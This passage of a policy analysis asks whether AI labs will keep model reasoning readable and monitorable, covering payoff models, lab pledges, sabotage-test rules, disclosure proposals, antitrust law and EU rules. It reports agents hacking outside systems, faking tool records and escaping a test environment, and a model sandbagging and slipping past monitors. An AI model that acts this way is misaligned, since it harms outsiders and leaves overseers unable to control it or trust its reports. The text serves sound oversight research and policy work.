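Suppose two labs each choose between a readable and an opaque model. The payoffs below are invented and could represent profit or influence over how AI develops. Lab A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Lab B readable | Lab B opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A readable | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A opaque | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is readable, lab A gets 3 by staying readable and 4 by switching to opaque reasoning. If lab B is opaque, lab A gets 1 by staying readable and 2 by switching. Whatever lab B does, lab A gains 1 by switching, and the same is true for lab B. Both therefore switch and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed readable. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

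The table leaves out what opacity costs the lab that chooses it. Developers read the chain of thought to find out why a model fails, and without it they may spend longer fixing faults or release a worse product. Call this loss d and subtract it from the opaque choice:

rival readable: opaque pays 4 − d, readable pays 3

rival opaque: opaque pays 2 − d, readable pays 1

A lab does better by staying readable if the loss d is greater than 1, whether its rival is readable or opaque. With a loss of 1.5, for example, an opaque lab gets 2.5 against a readable rival and 0.5 against an opaque one, so neither lab has a reason to switch. With a loss of 0.5, both labs still switch to opaque reasoning, and each ends up with only 1.5.

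The threshold of 1 in this example is the monitorability tax, which is what a lab gives up by keeping its reasoning readable. Competition will therefore preserve readable reasoning only if a lab's own loss from opacity is greater than the tax.

### Whether labs will protect monitoring for their own sake

There is good evidence that labs lose something useful when reasoning becomes less readable. OpenAI used its monitor's alerts to repair flawed training tasks. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also faked records of their tool use. Greenblatt thinks that with extensive latent reasoning, they could much more easily have invented an elaborate false account of events.

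Some people at OpenAI expect this loss to grow. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary that collects remarks from OpenAI's Micah Carroll, he predicts that monitorability and control will soon become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same small flaw in a model's aims can do more damage in a more capable model. The commentary extends this to irresponsible developers, who would also struggle to use or sell an unreliable system. If that is right, no lab could get far ahead by giving up monitoring.

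According to the same commentary, however, this probably won't happen soon enough. It describes a readable chain of thought as valuable to both the lab and the public, and predicts that labs will sacrifice too much of it by default. Timing also favours opacity, because a lab can advertise better performance at release, while the harm from being unable to explain a failure appears only after one occurs. The temptation may also grow as more readability is lost. If latent reasoning became ten times as efficient, a lab would need a very strong reason to avoid it.

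OpenAI's conduct gives some support to both views. It released GPT-6 Astra even though it had found in its own tests that the model was much harder to monitor than its predecessor. But it also kept the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests it did so partly to protect the chain of thought.

A looped design could make that restraint easy to abandon. An ordinary model's depth is fixed once training begins, but a lab may be able to train a looped model with few loops and raise the number later, with little or no further training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that competitive pressure could lead a lab to do this. According to the post, a model with twice GPT-4's depth probably couldn't silently work out a robust way to fake its tool records, but one with ten or twenty times that depth might.

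Using more loops may not be worthwhile, however. The post includes a survey of the research, written by Anthropic's Fable model, which found that larger looped models use fewer loops. The model by Geiping and colleagues averaged 32 loops in training, a later one called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest, uses two. If a few loops are also the efficient choice for leading models, competition would push labs to use a few loops but no more. The largest of these models has 20 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about leading models.

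### Damage that falls on other people

A lab deciding whether to accept less readable reasoning will count only the damage it expects to suffer itself. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents that harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. Opaque reasoning may not have caused any of these incidents, but they show that outsiders may be harmed when a lab loses control of its agents.

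To put this into the example, suppose that choosing an opaque model causes expected damage of 4 and the lab bears a fifth of it. The lab then counts a loss of

0.2 × 4 = 0.8

which is less than the 1 it gains by switching. It will choose the opaque model even though the total damage is four times its gain. It would have to bear more than a quarter of the damage before the readable choice became better for it. A lab can therefore understand the risk perfectly well and still take it. This is the main weakness in the argument that labs will protect monitoring out of self-interest, and it is why some researchers want governments to make labs answer for more of the damage.

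### How a false belief can start a race

In the example so far, each lab's best choice is the same whatever its rival does, so misjudging the rival wouldn't change that choice. Beliefs about rivals matter when each lab follows a norm only as long as it thinks the others do.

Ignoring other losses, suppose the first lab to go opaque loses 1.5 because staff, customers and governments trust it less, while a lab that follows loses nothing. A lab that goes opaque while its rival stays readable now gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by staying readable. If its rival is already opaque, it still gets 2 by going opaque and 1 by staying readable. Each lab will therefore stay readable as long as it expects the other to do the same.

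Now let p be the probability that a lab gives to its rival having already switched. Its average payoffs are

readable: 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

opaque: 2.5(1 − p) + 2p = 2.5 − 0.5p

A lab does better with opaque reasoning once it puts the probability p that its rival defects above one third. A rumour that raises p to 40% is therefore enough to make the lab switch, even if the rumour is false. The rival then responds to a real defection by switching too, and both labs end up with opaque reasoning.

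OpenAI feared something like this when The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Within hours, Jakub Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting", and disclosed the limit on Astra's depth. Carroll said a race based on the false belief that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning would be "incredibly stupid". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but after Pachocki's reply he described the increase in depth as minor.

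Outsiders have to take a statement like Pachocki's on trust, which limits its value. Greenblatt pointed out that it would also be true of a model that OpenAI runs with few loops for now but could easily run with more. More detail would help, but labs have commercial reasons to keep their designs secret. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI adds that secrecy also has a safety benefit, because publishing technical methods helps advanced capabilities spread. Secrecy protects a lab's lead but leaves rivals to guess what it is doing. Redwood Research proposes that companies share evidence about monitorability and have third parties review it, which could replace some of the guessing.

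### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki explained in the essay *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI depends so heavily on reading its models' reasoning. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how the values a model learns in training carry over to new situations, and he thinks nobody is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to check by experiment whether their alignment training has worked. He thinks being able to do this is arguably even more important at present than the training methods.

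OpenAI's "primary bet" for these checks has been chain-of-thought monitoring, combined with training that rewards only the results of reasoning. Pachocki accepts that monitoring will not reveal bad tendencies that need no written reasoning. He says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise it. A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on it.

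He now writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", as models get better at working without text and at controlling what they write. He hopes OpenAI can still improve monitorability, partly by combining the chain of thought with monitors trained to read a model's internal activations. But he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

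Pachocki says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. But OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He does not say that a great acceleration would be the right collective choice. This is the problem of the two labs again, applied to speed instead of readability. The strongest argument he sees for moving quickly is that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI, though he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

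*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI has no promising backup, and that OpenAI cited Astra's chains of thought as evidence that the model is well aligned. OpenAI answers in Astra's system card that its main protection is the model's alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. This is only partly reassuring, because if OpenAI uses monitoring to check alignment, weaker monitoring also reduces confidence in the main protection.

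### Whether a brittle method is worth defending

Achiam thinks people have placed too much weight on the chain of thought. He says protecting it has been worthwhile so far, but that it was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard and any strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. When Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break something useful early, Achiam went further, saying that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique is about as bad a strategy as he can imagine. He wants efforts to make models understandable to go far beyond the chain of thought.

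Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agrees that labs should preserve monitorability rather than the text itself. Roon predicts that within a year, monitors based on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) will be at least as good as monitors that read chains of thought.

Greenblatt does not expect interpretability to work that well so soon. He says monitors that read activations could outperform chain-of-thought monitors within a year simply because the chain of thought has lost nearly all its value, which would not be reassuring. He is also uneasy about relying on one AI to decode another's activations, because people could not easily check the result. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that interpretability makes the chain of thought expendable. He calls the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and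 interpretability, and says losing it would be a major tragedy.

Part of this dispute is about timing. Achiam is probably right that the method will not last, and OpenAI has made a similar forecast. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond it. But no replacement exists yet, and Shavit's reply still holds. A developer can work on interpretability while still refusing to train against the chain of thought, so the method's fragility is a better reason to develop alternatives than to abandon it early.

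People outside the field can also read a chain of thought, which might not be true of a better technical method. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that a written plan to deceive someone can alarm and persuade a non-specialist, while a reading of a model's activations would be much harder to explain or trust. This matters if a lab ever has to convince a government, or its own management, that a profitable model is dangerous.

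How much extra compute labs should accept to keep reasoning readable is harder to settle. If it is tens of per cent, as the estimates for looping suggest, accepting it to keep a working safety tool seems reasonable. If it is tenfold, few labs would accept it for long, and trying to make them could backfire. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* warns that labs might hold back together for a few years, then give up and put their computing power into the designs they had avoided. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would equal nearly a year and a half of that growth at once. The post calls this risk real but still leans towards preserving the chain of thought, because a few more years of readable reasoning would let researchers study models they can partly understand and use them for safety research.

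## Commitments and agreements between labs

A lab that is willing to keep its models' reasoning readable if its rivals do the same needs some reason to believe they will. A rival's promise provides that reason only if it is clear what would count as breaking it and outsiders can tell when that has happened. Labs have made several statements about monitorability, but few make clear what would count as breaking them.

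### What labs have promised

The nearest thing to a joint position is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on chain-of-thought monitorability. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum to work on safety and industry standards. In January it recommended four norms to developers:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability and report the results in model cards "as appropriate".
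- All else equal, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight.
- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The words "all else equal" greatly weaken the two norms they qualify, because a lab is tempted to break them only when all else is not equal. OpenAI released Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, about seven months after the brief. OpenAI could say that the technique improved the model, or that Astra still needs written reasoning for long problems, and either answer would fit the norm. The Forum illustrates the last norm with a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, and few labs would find that a hard choice. The Forum also accepts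 that process-based training might be the right approach even if it makes models harder to monitor.

OpenAI made a firmer promise in Astra's system card. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI does not name the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it or whether a later model has crossed it. The exception is sensible, since a better method might one day replace the chain of thought, but OpenAI would decide for itself when the exception applied.

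OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal of the research program", which is an aim rather than a limit. In November, OpenAI went on to call monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Such a safety case would eventually have to specify how much monitorability is enough, and that figure could serve as the limit.

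Anthropic's commitments concern how it trains its models. It has a rule against grading the chain of thought and a target for reducing accidental leaks of the chain of thought into the reward. Outsiders with access could check such a target, but a lab could meet it and still produce a model that is hard to monitor. Staff of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 position paper as individuals, so their signatures committed neither company. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained R1 partly on rewards for readable and harmless reasoning, a practice the Forum now advises against.

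None of these statements is legally binding, and a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. Some OpenAI staff wanted labs to make joint commitments. After the reports about Astra, Jasmine Wang called for several labs to commit to avoiding latent reasoning, and Tomek Korbak hoped that labs would agree never to train a large recurrent model, or any other model that people can't monitor. Micah Carroll argued that it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. Unlike Wang's and Korbak's proposals, which would restrict how labs build models, these bounds would limit how hard the finished models may be to monitor.

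### A rule about results

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed that labs use a model internally only if it cannot complete hard sabotage tasks without the lab's own monitoring catching it. The rule covers internal use because a lab's agents may work on its code and security long before any customer sees the model.

As in SHADE-Arena, the tests would give the model an ordinary task, such as fixing a billing program, and a secret one, such as copying a password to an outside server. A monitor about as capable as the model would watch, with whatever interpretability tools the lab uses in practice. The tester would try hard to help the model succeed, because the aim is to find out whether the model could fool the monitor, regardless of what it would do by default.

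People who disagree about the chain of thought could all accept this rule. Someone who believes that grading the reasoning makes models more open, or that interpretability can make latent reasoning safe, could show it by passing the test. A lab that failed could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. Hubinger also thinks the rule targets the most important claim in labs' current risk reports, that their models still can't carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed.

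Hubinger thinks the hardest question is how much help the tester should give the model. For now, a tester could train the model on the sabotage tasks themselves, and he expects that current models would still fail. Later this would probably be too strict, because a capable model might learn to beat almost any monitor it could practise against. The tester would then apply only as much pressure as the model is likely to face in real training. For example, if a lab's graders sometimes see the chain of thought, the test should include a similar amount of such grading.

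Astra shows how much would depend on such details. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitors, could sandbag undetected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. To decide whether Astra passed, someone would have to judge whether those tasks were hard enough to count, whether sandbagging is a form of sabotage, and how often a model may get past the monitors and still pass. OpenAI would have had a strong interest in each answer.

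Even a perfect score leaves room for argument. Suppose a monitor catches the model in all 200 attempts. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of evasion, with 95% confidence, at about

3 / 200 = 1.5%

If the model's agents then attempted sabotage at each of 10,000 real opportunities, up to 150 attempts could go unnoticed. This estimate also assumes that real opportunities resemble the test and that the model did not deliberately fail it.

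The lab would normally run these tests itself. An outside checker would need the model, the monitor and permission to train one against the other. A lab that wanted to cheat could choose easy tasks or make little effort to help the model, and then start using its new model on schedule. Outsiders would struggle to prove bad faith, because a weak test can also be an honest mistake. The rule would reveal little about a model's architecture but a lot about the lab's monitoring. Attackers could exploit those details, and a later model might learn them from its training data.

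### A rule about architecture

In reply to Hubinger, another participant in the discussion argued for a rule against training models with latent reasoning at all. Because this rule concerns architecture, it would settle the matter before training begins. A rule about results would lead to a new dispute over test methods each time a lab finished a model, when the pressure to release it is strongest.

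The critic also doubts that tests can replace readable reasoning, which sometimes reveals misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. A lab could therefore pass every test after losing much of what made the reasoning useful. Some people fear that latent reasoning makes models more likely to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. A test of the monitor would not show whether latent reasoning had had this effect.

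Hubinger answered that a lab seems more likely to drop a new technique from its next training run once it has clear evidence of harm than to give up a promising one before anyone has shown a problem. The critic agreed that evidence helps but doubted it would arrive in time, because a new design might mainly change how fast silent reasoning improves.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose an ordinary model and a latent one can both silently solve problems that take a person 10 minutes, and that this time doubles with each generation of the ordinary design but triples with each generation of the latent one:

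| | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 10 minutes | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Latent design | 10 minutes | 30 | 90 | 270 |

A test of the first generation shows no difference. In the second generation, the gap is small enough that people could blame it on leaked test problems, as AISI warned might have happened with Astra. By the fourth generation the gap is obvious, but the lab has spent years building tools and training methods around the latent design.

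Both arguments are good, but they apply to different changes. The danger of unlimited latent reasoning is clear from how it works, so labs have little reason to wait for test results before ruling it out. Another participant pointed out that a rule can define such designs exactly, as those in which hidden serial computation grows without limit. No rule can so exactly define the slow decline in faithfulness that comes from better pretraining or shorter reasoning, so labs can only measure how the model has changed.

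If labs had agreed to stay within twice GPT-4's opaque serial depth, Astra would have complied, by Jakub Pachocki's account, although it was much harder to monitor than its predecessor. A rule about results might have caught the drop in monitorability. But a lab with far deeper models could perhaps have passed a sabotage test by choosing the test carefully, and a limit on depth would have prevented the lab from complying with those models.

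The critic therefore suggested combining the two rules. Ruling out latent reasoning would remove some of the pressure to compromise the tests and give interpretability researchers more time. But labs might have to forgo a useful design even after someone had found a good way to monitor it. The Forum's norm on architecture addresses this by applying only until interpretability methods offer similar insight, though someone would still have to decide when they do.

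A lab that secretly broke a rule on architecture could get well ahead if latent reasoning proved as efficient as some researchers guess. But the violation would be hard to hide, because many engineers would work on the software that trains and runs the model. Inspecting a looped model once would not be enough, because the lab may be able to add loops afterward, so the inspector would have to check the model as the lab actually runs it.

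### Publishing the evidence

Labs could also agree to disclose their practices without agreeing on a limit. Hubinger's critic favoured this as a further option, because a lab has less reason to distort a result that can't block its release. Disclosure would also allow a wider range of tests, including some that are too unreliable to decide whether a model can be released. One possible test is to train a bad motive into a model and see whether investigators can find it.

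Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is the most detailed plan of this kind. It would apply to every general-purpose model inside a company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a bad architecture more easily early on. This eases the worry that nobody gives up a finished model.

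Companies would report the opaque serial depth of these models, including the deepest one in significant use and those their staff use most. They could express each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. For example, a company might say that its deepest model has 1.8 times the depth of a particular open model, without revealing how many layers its model has or whether the model loops them.

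An outside evaluator would verify the figure, which Redwood thinks is possible without seeing the design. The evaluator could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements. This protects secrets well but depends on candour. A company could mislead the evaluator if only a few people knew about a prototype, though a model in wide use would be much harder to conceal.

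Redwood suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning (its silent ability) with its overall ability, either instead of measuring depth or alongside it. Suppose that in past models, each 2-point rise in the overall score came with a 1-point rise in the silent score. If a new training method raises the overall score by 4 points, the trend predicts a 2-point rise in the silent score. If the silent score rose by 6 points instead, that would suggest the method favours hidden reasoning, regardless of the model's architecture. This comparison would detect changes in training that a depth figure misses.

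Redwood Research also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood suggests they could test a model by first asking it to evade the monitor, then searching for better prompts, and finally training it to do a secret task without the monitor noticing. Some training is necessary because a model might otherwise fail on purpose.

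Experts could test real misbehaviour in a similar way. They would collect cases from a company's records, look for the largest step in each that the model did not write down, and train the model to commit some of these acts without revealing its plans. If the model then also hid other kinds of misbehaviour, the company would know that concealment generalises.

The last part of the proposal is that each company publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would convince it that one of them was harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like each company to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to such architectures. This disclosure would give the earliest warning of a race, since it would come before any model existed. Companies would probably be least willing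 to reveal this information, because rivals would learn where they expect to make progress.

Cheating on disclosure would bring a lab less direct benefit than breaking a ban, because the plan forbids no design. But a lab that understated its depth could gain time, because its rivals might hold back while it moved ahead. Verified figures would guard against a race started by a false rumour and expose a real switch sooner.

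### Four figures for each model

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, asks developers for less information about architecture and more about the text of their models' chains of thought. Developers would let third parties read that text and would publish four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the quality of the reasoning, and detection and uplift describe how well monitoring works.

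The paper audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish. None of the three reports all four indicators, but each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. This helps anyone negotiating a standard, because a developer cannot easily claim that an indicator is impossible to report when a rival has reported it.

Comparing the figures between labs would be harder. Uplift, for example, is the increase in a monitor's detection rate when it can read the chain of thought, so it depends on how much the monitor detects without it. In OpenAI's 2025 coding experiment, reading the reasoning raised the detection rate from 60% to 95%, an uplift of 35 percentage points. If another model's actions were easier to interpret, a monitor might catch 80% without the reasoning and 95% with it. The uplift would then be only 15 points, although the monitor with access to the reasoning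 would catch just as much. Readers would need both the detection rate and the uplift, and would need to know which tests each lab had used.

A lab could make its figures look better by choosing favourable tests, which is one reason for third parties to read the reasoning themselves. This access exposes more than a depth figure does. The Forum declines to recommend that developers publish raw chains of thought, because competitors could train models on them and developers would feel pressure to tidy the text. Giving a few evaluators confidential access would largely avoid both problems.

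It is less clear who the evaluators should be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside teams within companies with "employee-like access". Elon Musk wants the leading American labs and three or four Chinese ones to test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them, and they would learn about each other's unreleased products.

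Rubio-Licht (2026) reports both ideas in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, along with a warning from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. Somebody also has to set measurement standards, report failed checks and require the company to fix the fault. Disclosure of monitorability has the same weakness. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it the same day.

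### How competition law limits agreements

Agreements between rival labs must also comply with antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by their effect on competition. A pact against looped models would stop labs from competing by using a technique that might make their products cheaper or better, so a court could treat it as a restraint of trade.

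An agreement between labs to preserve readable reasoning might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that rivals cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs would be making a similar argument if they said they needed the agreement because competition would otherwise destroy readable reasoning.

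European law has a comparable prohibition, with an exemption for some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs would differ from the carmakers in holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that would protect it. Still, the case shows that regulators will act against a pact that limits technical competition even when it does not affect prices.

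Joint safety standards are nevertheless common in many industries. They usually carry less legal risk when they have a sound technical basis, any company can help write them, and nobody uses them to shut out a competitor. Of the proposals, disclosure restrains labs least, because each can still build what it likes. A rule about results leaves labs free to choose their methods. A ban on an architecture removes a method, so it would need the strongest justification.

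Disclosure carries a legal risk if rivals exchange their plans directly, because the exchange can help them coordinate in other ways. Publishing the figures or sending them to an independent evaluator reduces this risk. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests avoiding it through commitments that are "technically not an agreement for legal reasons". Each lab could announce its own policy and hope that others followed, but a court could still find an agreement if the labs had privately arranged their announcements. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A legal requirement would remove the need for an agreement between labs.

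### The planned standards body

An industry body could write a common rule and approve the people who check compliance with it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed the idea over the summer. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

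Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, relays a report by The Information that the White House drafted an executive order, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against such a body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

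Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how labs should meet their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers remain unsettled. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the industry. Without similar powers, the new body could do little to a lab that ignored it.

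The tasks 李 lists do not include monitorability. The work on existing promises could cover it, because someone would have to decide what OpenAI's unnamed limit means. Outside testing could include Hubinger's sabotage tasks, and an accredited auditor could verify depth figures. The choice of people may also matter. The working group has considered Beth Barnes of METR, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, as a scientific adviser, though it may not have approached everyone on its list.

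The body would not at first assess Meta or many developers of open models, although it could if their models became capable enough. A lab that followed a rule on monitorability could therefore still lose customers to a competitor outside the agreement. Some people in the industry worry instead that the founders could use the standards to keep open-model developers out, which is the kind of exclusion that competition authorities look for.

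Meta has joined a wider but looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary, and in December the companies set dates for them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

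None of these commitments mentions the chain of thought, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A lab could still ask its new auditor to check how deep its models are and whether its graders can see the models' reasoning. Redwood's proposal describes how to check depth through interviews, and an auditor could do much of the grader check by reading a sample of what the graders receive.

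## What governments can require and verify

A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, while an industry standard binds only the labs that adopt it, and competition law may hinder a private agreement between labs. Governments can also buy only models with readable reasoning, or hold labs liable for more of the damage their models cause.

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues discuss voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. According to one of them, the choice depends on the monitorability tax, which is what labs give up by keeping their models' reasoning readable. If the tax is small, companies can coordinate voluntarily. If it is larger, a government could require monitorable reasoning from all sufficiently advanced models, or make it a condition of its own purchases. A government that feared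 research would then move abroad, or that its own industry would fall behind, might need an agreement with other countries.

### How each measure would change a lab's choice

Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps regardless of the size of the tax. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results in system cards. Governments should develop ways to verify compliance before they have a rule to enforce. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

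Publishing test results mainly helps a lab that would keep its models readable if it knew its rivals had done so, because published results make false rumours less likely to start a race. It does not make an opaque model less profitable. Research can reduce what labs lose by keeping models readable, for example by finding cheaper ways to train them. Labs have a weak incentive to pay for such work if their rivals can use the results for free, which is a good reason for governments to fund it.

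Governments can change labs' payoffs directly through procurement. In the earlier example of two labs, each gained 1 by switching to opaque reasoning. A government contract open only to models with readable reasoning would outweigh that gain if it was worth more than 1 to the lab. To judge which models qualify, the agency could start with the monitorability tests that OpenAI has made public. The contract would also have to cover the lab's internal models. Otherwise, the lab might sell the government a readable model and use an opaque one for its own research, where a loss of control could do the most harm. The government would also have to turn down better or cheaper opaque models, which a defence ministry in particular might not do for long.

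A binding limit works only if a lab expects to lose more by breaking it than it gains. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 5, the chance of detection has to be above

1 / 5 = 20%

If a violation has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain from it to deter a lab. If nobody can check compliance with a strict law, it may therefore achieve less than a mild law with good inspection, which is the best argument for developing ways to verify compliance first.

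Binding limits make sense when the disadvantage of keeping chain-of-thought faithful is too large for labs to accept voluntarily but small enough for a government to justify imposing. Lawmakers would still have to decide what to limit, and any number they wrote into law could be out of date within a year. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak said that most policy interventions in this area have complex trade-offs. He preferred developing measures of monitorability that could inform decisions about training and release.

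### Why holding back could backfire

By the time the report came out, one of its authors had become less sure that preserving the chain of thought was clearly beneficial. The report had focused on latent reasoning as the most worrying threat. While it was being finished, OpenAI and Apollo Research published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that was hard to decipher even though it was written in text. More reinforcement learning might therefore make monitoring unworkable even if every government banned latent reasoning.

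The author also worried that capability would jump suddenly if a rule held labs back for a few years and then collapsed. If training compute grew fivefold each year, after three years labs would have 125 times as much to put into the new designs. Without the rule, latent reasoning would have appeared earlier, in weaker models, and researchers would have had time to learn how those models fail.

This is a serious objection to a rule that ends abruptly. It is weaker against a limit on opaque serial depth that a regulator raises in small steps, with an exemption for small research models, because researchers could then study latent reasoning before anyone used it at scale. The objection also matters little for looped models if the gain from looping is only tens of per cent. Despite these doubts, the author leaned towards preserving the chain of thought.

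### What European law asks for

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, refers to chains of thought several times in its chapter on safety and security. That chapter concerns only the small number of companies that make the most advanced models. It asks them to do the following:

- Before releasing a model, report to the EU's AI Office on its risks, including any material change that affects how well safety measures work. One example in the code is a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". Another is a novel architecture that makes models substantially more efficient or capable.
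- Describe the model's architecture in outline in this report, and keep a detailed description that the AI Office can request.
- After release, give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to its chains of thought, "if available". Models that are no riskier than an already assessed one are exempt.
- Adopt suitable safety measures. The examples include removing training data that might lead to unfaithful chains of thought.

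None of this requires a developer to keep its model's reasoning readable. A company could report that the reasoning had become less legible, argue that the risk was still acceptable, and release the model. The access rule is weakest for models that reason entirely in internal states, where it matters most, because they have no chain of thought for an evaluator to read.

Astra's reasoning stayed mostly legible but became much harder to monitor. A developer that read the code's example narrowly might not report such a change, although the wider request for information about safety measures should cover it.

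Other parts of the code are stricter. With the AI Office's consent, a developer may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay, and that version must include the information on legibility and new architectures. A developer must also update the report if a change undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. One of the code's examples is a material change in a model's capabilities that results from using more computing power to answer. A lab that raised the number of loops in a released model could fall under this rule, and would then have to finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model.

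CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. A company can follow the voluntary code to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, or it can show this in some other way. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

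The Act itself does not mention chains of thought, so the Commission could not fine a lab merely because its model had become harder to monitor. It would have to show that the lab had breached one of the broader duties, for example by relying on a monitor that no longer worked. A signatory that concealed a known loss of legibility would struggle to claim that it had followed the code.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the incidents of summer 2026 happened at that stage, before the public had access to the models. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. To preserve monitorability, such a protocol could require labs to read their agents' reasoning during risky tests and stop a test when they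 can no longer read it.

### Access in Britain, incident reports in America

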